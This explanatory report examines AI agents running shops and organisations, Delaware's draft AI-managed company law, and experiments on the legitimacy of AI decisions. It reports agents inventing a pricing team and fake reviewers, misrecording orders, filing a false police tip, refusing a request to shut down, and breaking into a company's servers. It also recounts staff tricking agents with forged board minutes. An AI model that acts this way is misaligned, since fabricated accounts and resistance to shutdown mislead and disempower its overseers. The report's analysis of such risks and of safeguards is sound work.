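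Anthropic and Andon Labs suggested that the conversation had grown too long for the model to keep track of its goals. Anthropic added that this model had fewer safeguards than the ones its customers use. Both factors may have helped the reporter, but agents made similar mistakes elsewhere. During a vote in Anthropic's office on a name for the CEO agent, an employee claimed that a whole part of the company had voted for one option. Claudius believed this without evidence, then mistook the vote for one on who should be CEO and announced that a member of staff had been elected. The organisers had to step in. Another of Andon Labs' agents set up its own board of directors and made a customer the chairman.

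Even when an agent has good rules, somebody must have the power to change them, and the agent must be able to tell who that is. Claudius and Seymour couldn't tell their superiors' real decisions from fake ones, so anyone who could imitate the board could use its power without tampering with an agent's profile. Teaching agents to refuse orders to break their rules would not solve this, because the forged minutes relied on the rules: an agent that obeys its board should stop charging if the board tells it to.

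### How a company secretary would check

In many companies the secretary keeps the board's records. A competent secretary who received these minutes would not judge them by how official they looked, but would ask:

1. Did the meeting take place? The secretary normally sends out the notice and takes the minutes, so minutes of an unknown meeting are suspicious from the start.
2. Are the people named in them directors? The company has its own list. The forged minutes simply named people from the Slack channel.
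3. Could the board do this? The company's charter sets out its purposes, and the state where it is registered can confirm whether the charter is genuine.
4. Do the directors confirm it? The secretary would call the chair on a number already on file, not one printed on the document.

Until the answers came back, the shop would go on charging for snacks.

These checks take little intelligence. They need a source of information that the person presenting the paper can't alter, and a rule requiring the secretary to consult it. In the first trial, Claudius's instructions allowed it to ask Andon Labs questions for free, so an agent with that option could have made the fourth check with one message. Requiring that message would probably have helped, just as the required procedure for quoting prices did.

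Software could enforce the rule more reliably if each real director held a digital key and the checkout program rejected any policy change that too few of them had signed. The check has to be part of the program, because a customer might persuade an agent to skip it. DAOs have an advantage because an agent can read the result of a vote directly from the blockchain and ignore any document that contradicts it. But this wouldn't stop an attacker who wins a real vote, as Beanstalk's did.

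### Andon Market

In April 2026 Andon Labs opened a full-sized shop, Andon Market, in San Francisco. Stan (2026) reports in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* that the company signed a three-year lease and gave an agent called Luna $100,000, a corporate card and the goal of making a profit. Luna, which runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6, designed the brand, set the prices and opening hours, and filled the shelves with books, candles, prints and games. To fit out the shop, it found painters on Yelp, instructed them by phone and paid them, according to Andon Labs' launch post, quoted in Slashdot's *AI That Bankrupted a Vending Machine is Now Running a Store*.

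Luna also recruited the staff. It wrote the job advertisements and invited 20 candidates to phone interviews. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, told Good Morning America that Luna sometimes offered a job after about three minutes and at other times set a very high bar. This counts against the argument that agents treat applicants more consistently than people do. Some candidates didn't realise they were talking to an AI. Luna also tried to hire someone in Afghanistan, according to the OECD's *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (2026), an AI-written incident summary.

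Petersson has said that Luna has "full autonomy" apart from the lease, but Moneywise, which quotes him, adds that Andon Labs' staff still approve significant purchases. The last word varies with the decision:

| Decision | What Luna does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Prices, opening hours, small orders | Decides | Nothing beforehand |
| Large purchases | Proposes | Andon Labs approves |
| Hiring | Advertises, interviews, makes offers | Andon Labs is the legal employer and guarantees the pay |
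| Dismissal | Recommends | Andon Labs reviews the recommendation and carries it out |
| Work in the shop | Gives instructions, takes payment by phone | Clerks greet customers and restock shelves |

The company explained its role as employer by saying that no one's livelihood should depend on an AI's judgement alone. (Whether the law could recognise an AI as a company's manager is a separate question, which a proposal in Delaware addresses.)

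The first dismissal, in August 2026, shows that an agent may need a lot of human help with a decision that appears to be its own. A worker had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written an attendance policy months earlier but lost track of it, so it kept issuing warnings and arranging training. It recommended dismissal only after Andon Labs eventually told it to search its memory for its own rules and consider whether the worker was still suitable. Petersson said a human boss would probably have acted much sooner, and he took the case as evidence that an AI manager need not be harsher than a person. It may equally be evidence that an agent applies its rules only when it remembers them. MiDAS had bad rules but did not have this problem. A DAO whose agent judges applications over many months would need to give it the funding criteria every time.

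The clerks correct Luna in smaller ways. One told *IEEE Spectrum*, as quoted in Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), that it was almost as if he were running the store alongside an AI with a checklist. He sometimes ignores Luna's instructions to go to the back room because that would leave the shop floor unattended. Luna also keeps mistaking an electrical cover in the floor for a coaster and asking him to pick it up. He still considers Luna a "decent manager" who is flexible about time off. Another employee called Luna "a damn near non-entity" in Pirate Wires' *The First Human Fired by AI* and said he had never had an easier job.

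At a café that Andon Labs opened in Stockholm, an AI agent named Mona ordered 120 eggs although the café has no stove, then suggested cooking them in a high-speed oven. The staff replied that the eggs would probably explode (Willison, 2026, *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*). Workers who ignore a foolish instruction provide a kind of unplanned human review, which would be missing if a smart contract carried out the agent's decisions.

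Andon Market has not made a profit. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reported that Luna predicted one within three months, which the shop's founders thought unlikely. By September the $100,000 had shrunk to $60,000, and an SFGate reporter quoted by Slashdot found that revenue was far below the cost of running the AI model. If the shop keeps losing $8,000 a month, the remaining money will last less than eight months, although some of the early spending was on painting and furniture and won't be repeated. It is hard to know how much of this is Luna's fault, because new shops often lose money at first and no human manager ran a similar shop nearby on the same budget for comparison.

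### How long a mistake can go unnoticed

People noticed most of these errors quickly because they were standing in the shop or reading the chat. But even with only seven vending machines, Andon Labs could not read everything its agents produced. Its staff followed nearly all customer conversations, but not the agents' reasoning, their messages to each other or every use of their tools. The company had other AI models watch for obvious misbehaviour, but to save money it showed them only short stretches of text, and they often couldn't tell whether an agent's statements were true.

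The agents' own assurances were unreliable. When asked who made sure prices were fair, one agent invented a pricing team and said at least two of its members reviewed every change. When pressed, it gave four names. An applicant who asks an agent whether a person checked its decision could get an equally false answer.

A case outside the shops shows how long discovery can take. In July 2026 Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller Anthropic model, submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Anthropic disclosed this in October, along with other unintended actions on real websites, in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. The tip did little damage because the police site's system had marked it as spam. But the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's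 Claude AI submits a false tip...* (2026). One case cannot establish a typical delay, and any average would leave out the acts that nobody finds. Still, Anthropic studies its models' behaviour closely, and few DAOs could watch their agents as well.

If a fault keeps recurring, the harm grows with the delay. Suppose an agent makes k decisions a day, a share p of them are wrong, and T days pass before anyone notices. It will then have made

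k × p × T

wrong decisions. An agent that pays 20 grants a day, 2% of them wrongly, would make 24 wrong payments in 60 days. Now suppose that someone reads five of the day's 20 grants after the money has gone out, and can recognise the fault and stop the agent. On average that person finds the first wrong payment after 50 readings, or ten days, by which time the agent has made about four. At $10,000 a grant, the loss falls from $240,000 to $40,000, even though nobody reviewed any payment beforehand.

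How soon people complain about a mistake depends on whom it hurts. Applicants have a reason to protest when an agent wrongly rejects them, but a reason to keep quiet when it pays them by mistake. In the *Journal*'s newsroom, the people best placed to report that the snacks were free had a reason not to, because they were eating them. A DAO that relies on complaints would therefore hear mostly about wrong rejections, while mistaken payments drained its treasury.

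### What newer models have changed

Agents have become better at ordinary trade. In June 2026, Petersson said he didn't think people could do much better than the agent running the vending machine in Anthropic's office (Lichtenberg 2026, *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine*). He gave no figures, and he has a commercial interest in the claim. The improvement in Anthropic's own shop is better documented, but its cause is uncertain because the models, tools and instructions all changed during the second phase, and employees were also growing tired of haggling.

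There is less evidence that agents have learned to check who is giving them orders. About 25 Fortune journalists tested a newer agent, Vendo, before a conference in June 2026. One gave it a forged letter on hotel stationery that named senior colleagues and presented a request as officially approved. Vendo refused the request. But the letter seems to have asked for goods that Vendo had already refused, such as firearms or marijuana, so Vendo may have rejected the goods without doubting the letter. A fairer test would check whether the agent can tell a forged order for something harmless from a genuine one.

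Vendo also refused when a journalist asked it to shut itself down and hand control to a person. Refusing was right if the journalist had no authority over it, but would have been dangerous if the request had come from its owner, Andon Labs. The test didn't include a real order from Andon Labs.

### From a shop to an organisation

In one respect, small shops are probably an easier test for agents than a city or a large DAO, which has far more going on at once. Petersson acknowledges that agents do best with a single, simple task. When dozens of requests arrived at once, Vendo lost track of several orders, recorded items as bought when they were not, and then ordered everything the night before the conference. Petersson nevertheless expects AI to be able to run a company like Walmart within about two years. Andon Labs has since opened its software, Pion, to other businesses through a waiting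 list, so there may soon be evidence from a wider range of businesses.

In another respect the shops may be too harsh a test. Unlike ordinary customers, Anthropic's employees and the *Journal*'s reporters tried to break the agents for fun, several times a day in some offices. But they could win only a free drink or a games console. A treasury of $20 million would attract people with the skill and patience to do much worse, and the shops can't show how well an agent would resist them.

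Shops also have a much clearer purpose than most organisations. Luna is supposed to make a profit, and the sales figures soon show whether it has. Members of a DAO may disagree about what its money is for, and a bad grant can look sound for years. Customers who dislike Luna's choices can shop elsewhere, so Luna never has to persuade them to accept its decisions.

Finally, each shop had an owner whose authority nobody seriously disputed. When Claudius announced the wrong CEO, Anthropic could put Seymour Cash back in charge. A DAO that had let its agents change the voting rules might have nobody with the power to do that.

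## Delaware's proposed company managed by an AI agent

Luna runs Andon Market day to day, but Andon Labs signed the lease and legally employs the clerks. A draft bill in Delaware would create a new kind of company, the Artificial Intelligence Company (AIC), with an AI agent as its legal manager, a single owner, and no human manager or board. Delaware's company law matters far beyond the state. *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* (Quinn, 2026) reports that nearly 2.3 million businesses are registered there, including more than two-thirds of the Fortune 500.

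The bill, the Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), is a draft dated 2 June. One of its two chapters would set up a test programme, and the other would create the AIC. The bill was still a draft in early December 2026. Quinn reported on 19 November that nobody had introduced it, and a legislator on the committee behind it told Spotlight Delaware that the General Assembly would not consider it until 2027. To pass, it would need the votes of three-fifths of the members of each house, because it imposes a tax.

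### How far existing law already goes

Delaware requires every corporate director to be a natural person, meaning a human, so an AI agent can advise a board or draft its decisions but cannot hold a seat.

The limited liability company (LLC) is more flexible. It needs no board, and its owners, called members, write an operating agreement that settles how the company makes decisions. In 2014 the law professor Shawn Bayern argued that this was enough to put software in charge without any new law. His method has four steps:

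1. A person forms an LLC and is its only member.
2. The person adopts an operating agreement under which the company does whatever a certain program decides.
3. The company receives money or other property.
4. The person withdraws, leaving a company with no members that the agreement still binds to the program.

The program never becomes a legal person, but it controls one because the law enforces the agreement, which refers to the program's output. Delaware looks like a good place to try this because its LLC law declares a policy of giving "maximum effect" to freedom of contract, as Bayern (2021) notes in *Business Law Beyond Business*. The fourth step is the weak point because many LLC laws, including Delaware's, dissolve a company left without members unless someone steps in.

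Wyoming took a different route. Its 2021 law, since amended, originally let a DAO register as an LLC and declare itself "algorithmically managed", which put its smart contracts in charge. The contracts had to be updatable. The law was written for fixed programs and did not deal with an agent that weighs up a proposal and might decide differently next week. Some lawyers have nevertheless considered combining a DAO LLC with an AI agent. Brooklyn Law School's *BLIP Clinic Explores Law in the Age of AI* (2025) describes a plan for an "AI DAO LLC" whose first business would be inventing things, and concedes that the plan's viability is uncertain.

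Under Delaware's draft, the company is the legal person and the agent only manages it. *Do AIs Dream of Electric Boards?* (Rhee, 2024) discusses going further and making a sufficiently advanced AI itself a legal person, able to serve as a director or a partner. *Capitalizing Untethered AI Agents* (Pearson) reports that a handful of states are moving in the other direction, with bills to bar AI from legal personhood.

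The draft also rules out Bayern's fourth step. An AIC must have exactly one member, dissolves if it has none, and cannot be owned by another AIC. But the member may be an ordinary LLC, and the draft does not require a human to own that LLC. It does require the member to name an individual as its representative, though this person does not become liable for the AIC's debts.

### Who may take part in the test

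During the test, AICs could exist only inside a "regulatory sandbox", a programme in which selected businesses try something new under supervision and with some rules lifted. The sandbox would last 30 months, and each participant would have up to 24 months for its test. The Act would expire 36 months after becoming law.

A committee with ten voting members would decide which applicants to admit. The members would be the Secretary of State, the Attorney General, the Chief Justice, the chair of the state's AI Commission, two lawyers and two people with AI experience chosen by the governor, and two people chosen by the Secretary of State. Approval would take six votes. Four legislators could attend but not vote.

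The Secretary of State would have much influence. The Secretary would chair the committee, have one vote, and appoint two more voting members, who could be dismissed at any time. The Secretary or a designee would also serve as administrator, reviewing each application within ten business days and recommending an answer. The Secretary would also set the minimum capital that every AIC must hold.

Applicants may ask to be excused from particular state laws, regulations or licences. The agency in charge of a rule can refuse to waive it, and the committee must accept the refusal. Criminal law, consumer protection law and liability for damages still apply.

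The AIC chapter allows an individual to own an AIC, but the sandbox chapter takes precedence and admits only businesses and other entities organised in Delaware. An AIC may also test its service only with entities, not individuals. Andon Market could not take part in its present form, because it sells to anyone who walks in. A DAO's AIC could pay grants to programmers' companies, but not to individual programmers.

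A DAO could not register its token holders as members of an AIC, because an AIC may have only one member. The DAO would first have to form an ordinary Delaware company and make that company the AIC's member.

### The agent's powers and the owner's

The AI agent manages the AIC's business and can bind it to contracts. The agent may pursue any lawful purpose except banking, as long as it stays within a "reasonably detailed" statement that the member files. It can also decide to pay profits to the member. John Mark Zeberkiewicz, the corporate lawyer who wrote most of the draft, told Spotlight Delaware that an AIC could do anything a company can do, including filing and defending lawsuits. But under the draft, only the member can start a lawsuit in the company's name.

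The member supplies the capital and can see all the company's records. It may retrain the agent, change the company's purpose or close the company. If the company loses its agent, the member has to run the business itself and designate a new agent within 30 days.

The draft is less clear about whether the member may check individual decisions before they take effect. It defines an AI agent as software that acts "without routine human supervision or intervention", so a company in which people approve every large purchase, as Andon Labs does for Luna, might not qualify. The agent has to obey the operating agreement, so the agreement could presumably cap its spending. But the agreement cannot change the rule that the agent manages the company, and a clause requiring human approval of large payments might count as changing it. A cautious owner would want the legislature to settle this, because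 the draft leaves out human review and could also discourage it.

The member can also change the agent while keeping the same company. The operating agreement must summarise the agent's "structure, abilities, and training", but the member needs to amend it only if the summary becomes incorrect. No clause expressly requires the committee to approve a new model. The committee would have good reason to make such approval a condition of entry, because GPT-4-mini and GPT-5 judged PowerDAO's proposals so differently.

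### Supervision and secrecy

The state would supervise AICs mainly through reports and the threat of closure. Each applicant must swear to notify the administrator promptly of any "adverse event", a term the draft leaves for the committee to define. It must also keep records for two years after the test and hand them over on request. The duty to report has little effect until somebody notices the event, and Anthropic took two months to detect and report the false tip that its model sent to the Philadelphia police.

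Applicants must also swear that they have the technical means to terminate the agent, and describe how they would stop unauthorised activity in an emergency. The administrator can suspend a participant immediately and order its AIC dissolved if there are reasonable grounds to believe it has broken the law, gone beyond its purpose or harmed the state's residents. These powers are useful, but shutting down an agent only stops it from making further decisions.

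The public would learn little of this while it was happening. Records that participants give to the administrator or the committee are exempt from Delaware's freedom of information law. Officials may share these records with other regulators, auditors and grand juries, but participants may not publish complaints against them or the results of investigations unless a law requires it. Businesses get more information, because before dealing with them an AIC must say who owns it, that the state does not endorse it, when the test will end and where to complain.

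The committee may publish interim reports and must publish a final one within six months of the last test. If the programme starts as late as the draft allows and a test runs to the final day, that deadline falls six months after the Act expires. Legislators might then have to decide whether to renew the law before they see the results.

The committee's decisions to admit, reject or expel a company would not be open to judicial review under the state's administrative law, or "otherwise appealable". A participant suspended by the administrator could appeal, but only to the committee, which the Secretary of State chairs. But a business in a dispute with an AIC over a transaction could sue in the Court of Chancery, Delaware's court for company cases.

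### Who pays for a $1 million loss

Suppose an AIC runs cold stores for food companies. It has $100,000 in cash and no debts, and the Secretary of State has set the minimum capital at $50,000. Its agent switches off a freezer to save electricity, and $1 million worth of a customer's fish spoils. The customer sues the company and wins.

Under the ordinary rule of limited liability, only the AIC owes the debt, so the customer collects at most $100,000 and bears the other $900,000. The member loses only the money it put in.

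The draft makes several exceptions:

- **Too little capital.** The member loses part of its protection if the AIC was not "adequately capitalized" when the freezer went off. The customer would still have to persuade the court that the AIC was merely the member's instrument, or that it acted as the member's agent. One test is whether the AIC had enough capital for its kind of business, and the customer could argue that $100,000 was never enough for a company that stores $1 million of fish.
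- **Fraud or wilful lawbreaking.** The member is liable if it used the AIC for either. "Willful" is broader here than in everyday speech, since it includes a violation by someone who should have known that the law prohibited such conduct.
- **Business outside the stated purpose.** Suppose the statement of purpose covers food and the agent had begun storing vaccines for clinics. If vaccines had spoiled instead of fish, the member would be liable if it should have known about the new business. It has access to the company's records, so it could hardly defend itself by saying that it never looked at them.
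- **The member's own conduct.** Other laws still apply to what the member itself does. If it installed a new model without testing it and the model caused the loss, the customer could sue it for negligence.
- **Improper payouts.** If the agent sends the member $40,000 after the accident, and the member knows that this leaves the AIC short of capital, it has to give the money back.

The table shows the results for a member that has enough money to pay:

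| What the court finds | AIC pays | Member pays | Customer's remaining loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| No exception applies | $100,000 | $0 | $900,000 |
| Too little capital, and the AIC was the member's instrument | $100,000 | $900,000 | $0 |
| Fraud or wilful lawbreaking by the member | $100,000 | $900,000 | $0 |
| The member should have known of business outside the purpose | $100,000 | $900,000 | $0 |
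| The member's own negligence caused the loss | $100,000 | $900,000 | $0 |
| The member knowingly took an improper payout of $40,000 | $60,000 | $40,000 | $900,000 |

Wilful lawbreaking could be easier to prove against the AIC than against a human-run company, because the draft presumes that an agent knows every fact it can derive from its training and intended every consequence an ordinarily prudent person would have foreseen. But the member is liable only if it "used" the AIC to break the law, which the agent's presumed knowledge doesn't prove.

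Another clause could change the result in the first row of the table. The member must make additional contributions "as necessary to keep the AIC adequately capitalized", and creditors may enforce this duty. To be adequately capitalized, the AIC must have assets greater than its liabilities plus the minimum capital, a total of $1,050,000 here. Read literally, the clause would leave the member with almost no protection from the shield, because the member would have to pay in just over $950,000. Of this, $900,000 would go to the customer and the rest would rebuild the minimum capital.

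A court might not read it that way, because the draft also says the member is not liable for the AIC's debts "by way of contribution or otherwise" merely because it is the member. Asking whether the AIC had enough capital at the time of the accident would also have little point if the member had to cover the loss anyway. The draft does not explain how the clauses fit together, so the court would have to choose between the two readings.

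Delaware's LLC law already lets creditors enforce some promised contributions. In one Delaware court opinion, a co-founder never paid in the capital that was supposed to repay a friend's loan. Four years later, the friend gave notice that the loan was overdue, and then had to sue. That co-founder had broken a specific promise, whereas the AIC's owner would owe whatever amount the agent's mistakes made necessary.

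A customer who wins a judgment against the member can also collect only what the member is able to pay. If the member is an LLC with $200,000 in assets, the customer collects $300,000 in total and loses $700,000, even where an exception applies. Applicants have to prove that they are adequately capitalized when they apply, but only the AIC has to remain adequately capitalized afterwards.

Insurance could do more for the customer than any of the exceptions, because a $1 million policy would pay the claim without a dispute over the member's conduct. The draft permits the AIC to buy insurance but does not require it. In an article carried by Technical.ly, Gervais and Nay (2023) suggested that business partners would demand it anyway, as they usually do. A food company could refuse to store its fish with an uninsured AIC, but the owner of the bakery next door has no such choice, and the same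 limit on liability applies if the faulty freezer starts a fire that burns the bakery down. The D&O Diary's *Brave New World* calls the AIC, which has no directors or officers, an entirely new challenge for the insurance that protects them.

### The case for a legal identity

Supporters think the bill would make it easier to hold somebody responsible for what an AI agent does. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026) make the fullest case in *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents*. John Nay heads Norm Ai, the company leading the partnership that is developing the framework, and Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez is Delaware's Secretary of State. They argue that AI agents can already trade on their own and that a ban would fail, because the activity would move offshore or onto anonymous networks that no court can reach. If the law gives an agent a company instead, they say, its conduct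 can be traced and anyone it harms can seek damages from the company. The state can also watch how such companies behave before it writes permanent rules.

Patrick Callahan, who chairs the state committee that proposed the bill, told a meeting in June that the investment bank Morgan Stanley was already giving AI agents access to stock trading platforms. He said that no party was clearly accountable when such agents made mistakes.

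It can be hard to identify which agent is responsible. *How to Count AIs* (2026) gives the example of a group that includes 18 copies of Claude, some modules of a future GPT model and several smaller models acting together, which might be one agent or many. A court cannot assign blame until it decides which. A registered company with an owner, a registration number and a record of its agent's actions would make this much simpler, because the company is responsible for the result however many models took part.

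The argument is weaker where a known business uses an agent under its own name. When OpenAI's agents broke into the servers of the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI was a clear target for a lawsuit, as Pearson writes. If a large food company's agent switches off the freezer, the customer can sue the food company. If that company moves its agent into an AIC with $100,000, the customer still has a defined target, but one with much less money. The argument is stronger for agents that nobody admits to running, but someone who wants to hide is unlikely to apply to a committee that includes the Attorney General.

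Traceability also depends on whether the records are accurate. The agent has to document each action in a signed record, which would show where an entry came from but not whether it was true. An agent can invent entries, as Claudius did, so a court would do better to rely on records from the bank, the electricity meter and the customer.

### Objections from opposite directions

Andrew Baker, a law professor at Berkeley, told the *Financial Times* that the bill's shield for owners looked too generous and that its supporters had not sufficiently justified it, according to TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026).

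Ann Lipton has nearly the opposite doubt. She questions whether an AIC would give owners the intended protection, as Jenkins (2026) reports in *Delaware Contemplates an “Artificial Intelligence Company”*. The clause on additional contributions is one reason to share this doubt. Both objections could be sound, because the draft may protect owners too much or hardly at all, depending on how it is read. Jenkins objects more bluntly, asking why anyone would want to protect the owners of Skynet, the murderous AI of the *Terminator* films, from liability.

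Zeberkiewicz answers that the liability shield is the same as any LLC's and gives companies a reason to join the test. An LLC that uses an AI agent today does already limit its owners' losses. But an ordinary company also has human managers, who can be personally liable for wrongs they commit themselves. An AIC replaces them with a manager that has no money and cannot be punished, so the victim has one fewer person to sue.

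How much this takes away depends on the case. A manager who carelessly switched off the freezer might well have to pay, but directors who merely failed to supervise the business probably would not. Delaware's courts hold directors liable only for a "sustained or systematic failure" of oversight, according to a ruling quoted in *AI Comes to the Board Room in a Black Box*. Even so, directors who could be sued have a reason to ask questions. Under the bill, the member owes the AIC duties of loyalty and care, which may give the member a similar reason, but only the member can sue in the AIC's name.

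Representative James Comer, a Kentucky Republican who chairs the House Oversight Committee, is investigating the plan. On 26 October 2026 he wrote to Governor Matt Meyer asking for documents on safety assessments and the industry's involvement, and warned that the investigation could lead to federal legislation restricting what states do on AI. In a news release listed by Targeted News Service, Comer complained of a "lack of transparency". Meyer's office replied that it was reviewing the letter, according to TechSpot.

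The draft's confidentiality rules and the interests of its supporters give that complaint some substance. Nay's company would help shape a market in which it hopes to do business. Delaware gets more than $2 billion a year, about a third of its revenue, from companies registered there, and Patibanda-Sanchez has described a new type of company as a "huge benefit" to that income. She has also defended the sandbox by arguing that the state should test AICs before deciding whether to allow them permanently. Both interests are reasons to publish the test results, though neither shows that the bill is a bad idea.

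The draft also leaves a lot to the committee's judgement. When Spotlight Delaware asked whether an AIC could run a small nuclear power plant, Zeberkiewicz said "fair enough" and added that no company would do that in the real world. The bill does not forbid it, though other laws might.

### Suing over harm and contesting a decision

The dispute has mostly been about who pays when an AIC causes harm. Members of a DAO would often complain instead that the agent made a decision they disagree with, and a right to damages doesn't help them much with that.

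Suppose a DAO forms a Delaware LLC, makes it the sole member of an AIC and lets the AIC's agent award grants. The agent refuses to fund a security audit that many token holders want and spends the money on advertising. It has broken no law or contract and caused no loss that a court would recognise, so there are no grounds to sue. Even if there were, the token holders wanted the audit rather than compensation.

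Courts seldom help with complaints like this in ordinary companies either. Under Delaware's business judgment rule, as *AI In The C-Suite* explains, they generally do not review directors' business decisions. Shareholders can vote for other directors instead. An AIC has no election of this kind, and its only member has all the power to replace the agent. Each person's position in the example would be roughly as follows:

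| Person | Can claim money for harm | Can change or stop the agent's decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Business that deals with the AIC | Yes, from the AIC and sometimes from the member | May complain to the state; as a creditor, may ask a court to dissolve the AIC for cause |
| Bystander whose property it damages | Yes, on the same terms | As a creditor, may ask a court to dissolve the AIC for cause |
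| The LLC that is the sole member | May sue to enforce its own rights | Yes, by retraining or replacing the agent or closing the AIC |
| Token holder in the DAO | Usually not | Only if the LLC's own rules provide for it |
| Company refused a grant | Usually not | No |

The fourth row depends on an agreement that the bill does not regulate. Token holders keep some control if the LLC's rules let them vote to replace the agent, but they have none if the rules give that choice to a founder or another AI agent. The draft also doesn't give them a right to see the AIC's records. A refused company is in a weaker position than a person covered by Article 22 of the GDPR, which lets people contest certain automated decisions without proving a financial loss.

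A DAO could write such rights into the LLC's agreement, for example by letting a tenth of the token holders demand the agent's records and letting a majority suspend the agent's power to make new grants. Those rights would cost little and would not depend on how a court read the liability clauses. But the members would have to agree on them before handing over any money, while they still controlled the treasury.

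## Legitimacy: an experiment on EU budget decisions and the arguments of principle

Delaware's draft bill would make an AI agent's authority lawful, but members could still object that the agent has no right to decide for them. This objection includes a prediction, which experiments can test, that people will accept an AI's decisions less readily than those of a human decision-making body. It also includes a moral claim that people have good reason to refuse the AI's decisions, and settling that requires argument.

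### One budget, decided three ways

*Artificial Intelligence for EU Decision-Making* (Starke and Lünich, 2020) reports an experiment that tested the prediction on 572 people in Germany in April 2019. Everyone read a short text about how the European Union divides its annual budget and saw the same pie chart of the result. Only the closing paragraph differed. In it, 182 people read that politicians decide, as they do now, and 204 read that an AI system decides alone. The other 186 read that an AI system makes suggestions, which politicians then pass.

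Respondents rated the process on three aspects, which political scientists call input, throughput and output legitimacy:

- **Having a say:** whether all citizens could take part and people like them could influence the decision.
- **A fair process:** whether the procedure was fair, satisfactory and appropriate.
- **Good results:** whether the process would achieve goals such as protecting the environment, and whether respondents agreed with the decision.

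The table shows how far each AI arrangement scored above or below politicians deciding alone, on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Measure | AI suggests, politicians decide | AI decides alone |
|---|---|---|
| Having a say | −0.26 | −0.49 |
| Fair process | −0.07 | −0.35 |
| Achieving the goals | −0.08 | −0.22 |
| Agreement with the decision | +0.03 | −0.35 |

Chance could explain the last three figures in the middle column, but none of the others. AI deciding alone scored lower on every measure even though the budget was identical, so people liked the same division of money less because of who made it. The drops are moderate, but on having a say, even the politicians scored only 1.90, which left little room for a lower score.

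The respondents were volunteers and 59% had a degree or similar qualification, so they weren't representative of Germany. Some may also not have understood that the AI decided alone, because people who had read this still rated the politicians' role at 2.63 out of 5. The experiment may therefore understate how strongly people would react to a decision in which no politician took part.

When politicians approved the AI's suggestions, participants rated the process and the results about as highly as when politicians decided alone, but approval made up less than half of the loss in ratings for having a say. Participants weren't told that politicians would check the suggestions, so a politician who signed everything unread, as Green fears, might have received the same ratings. High acceptance therefore doesn't show that human review is working.

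### What later experiments add

Lünich, Roth and Starke (2026), in *With AI through the energy crisis?*, used similar measures in a survey of 1,205 Germans about sites for wind turbines. Either a citizens' council or an AI system proposed the sites, and a regional authority had to approve them. Respondents rated the AI version 0.23 points lower on having a say, but their ratings of the process and results did not detectably differ between the two versions. Part of that gap may reflect the appeal of a citizens' council, which ordinary planning decisions seldom include.

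The survey took place in summer 2022, during Europe's energy crisis, and half the respondents also read a minister's warning that energy can be a weapon. The warning did not make them more willing to accept the AI version. This is slight evidence that urgency does not increase acceptance, though most respondents already knew about the crisis.

People react much more strongly when they think about what could go wrong. Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, had about 1,200 people in the UK read descriptions of tax, welfare and bail decisions. When the text mentioned only AI's benefits, average trust in government was 3.71 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.21 for human officials, but people also felt less in control.

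Other versions added a paragraph about one risk: that officials would lose the ability to work without AI, that people could not properly challenge the AI's decisions, or that people could not understand those decisions. Trust then fell below its level for human officials. The share of participants who felt they were losing control was 45.4% with human officials and 81.6% after the paragraph on officials' dependence on AI. Wuttke and colleagues warn of "failure by success", in which early gains in efficiency win support for a system whose drawbacks become clear later. But no participants read a similar paragraph about the faults of human officials, so trust may have fallen partly because people react to criticism of any kind.

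AI may do more for acceptance of a decision by helping the losing side understand the winners. *AI and Collective Decisions* (Fulay, 2026) reports an experiment with 181 people who all faced decisions that went against their wishes. Participants who explored a display of other people's experiences of the issue, collected by an AI interviewer, rated the decisions as more legitimate. A DAO could use AI this way without letting it decide anything.

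### Why the surveys disagree

Surveys give very different impressions of how many people would let AI govern. Three examples are Rasmussen Reports' *41% of Young Voters Would Give Artificial Intelligence Government Power* (2025), Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (summer 2026), and the Collective Intelligence Project's online survey in 69 countries.

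| Survey | Respondents | Statement or proposal | In favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rasmussen Reports | 1,496 likely US voters under 40 | An advanced AI should control most public policy decisions | 41% |
| Rutgers | 5,154 US adults | AI may make the final call on hiring, loans or parole without supervision | Under 10% |
| Collective Intelligence Project | 1,103 people, mostly under 35 | AI could make better decisions for me than elected representatives | 36.6% |
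| Collective Intelligence Project | The same survey | I would most like AI to make community decisions on my behalf | 3.7% |

The last two rows are the most informative because they come from the same survey. The number of people who thought AI could decide better was about ten times the number who wanted it to decide. Only 8.4% wanted another person to decide for them, so most objected to handing the decision to anyone, human or AI. The most popular choice, at 49.7%, was for AI to explain the issues and people to decide. 65.8% said AI should never decide the rules everyone lives under, even if it were more accurate than humans.

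Rasmussen's high figure partly reflects its question, which began "If AI continues to improve", according to The Washington Times (2025), so respondents were judging an imagined future system. The Heartland Institute, a free-market group that sponsored the poll, presented the result as a warning about young people's disillusionment. Rutgers asked about specific decisions and counted support for AI assistance separately. For hiring, 34% would let AI assist but not make the final call. These respondents would have no suitable answer to a question that offered only support or opposition.

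Support for AI decision-making also depends on whom people compare the AI with. In the Collective Intelligence Project's *Democracy and AI* (2025), 58% agreed that AI could make better decisions for them than their local elected representatives. Agnew, the organisation's research director, reports that 37% agreed with a similar statement about government. The samples may also differ, so the wording may not explain the whole gap.

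Pickering, Hansen and Sunahara (2025), in *Democracy by algorithm?*, asked the same people in the UK and Japan about two proposals. On a scale from 1 to 5, support for AI helping members of parliament averaged 2.12 in the UK and 2.48 in Japan. Support for "AI or robots taking decisions for politicians" averaged 1.40 in the UK and 2.21 in Japan. The mention of robots may have put some people off, but it is unlikely to be the only reason nearly four in five Britons gave this proposal the lowest score.

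There is little evidence from real elections. An "AI mayor" stood in Tama, a suburb of Tokyo, and won 4,013 votes in 2018, but *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* reports that its support fell in later elections. None of these surveys asked members of a DAO, who chose to join an organisation run partly by software and may be more willing to let AI make decisions. A DAO that surveys its members should ask about a particular decision, say who could stop it, and offer AI advice as an alternative to an AI decision.

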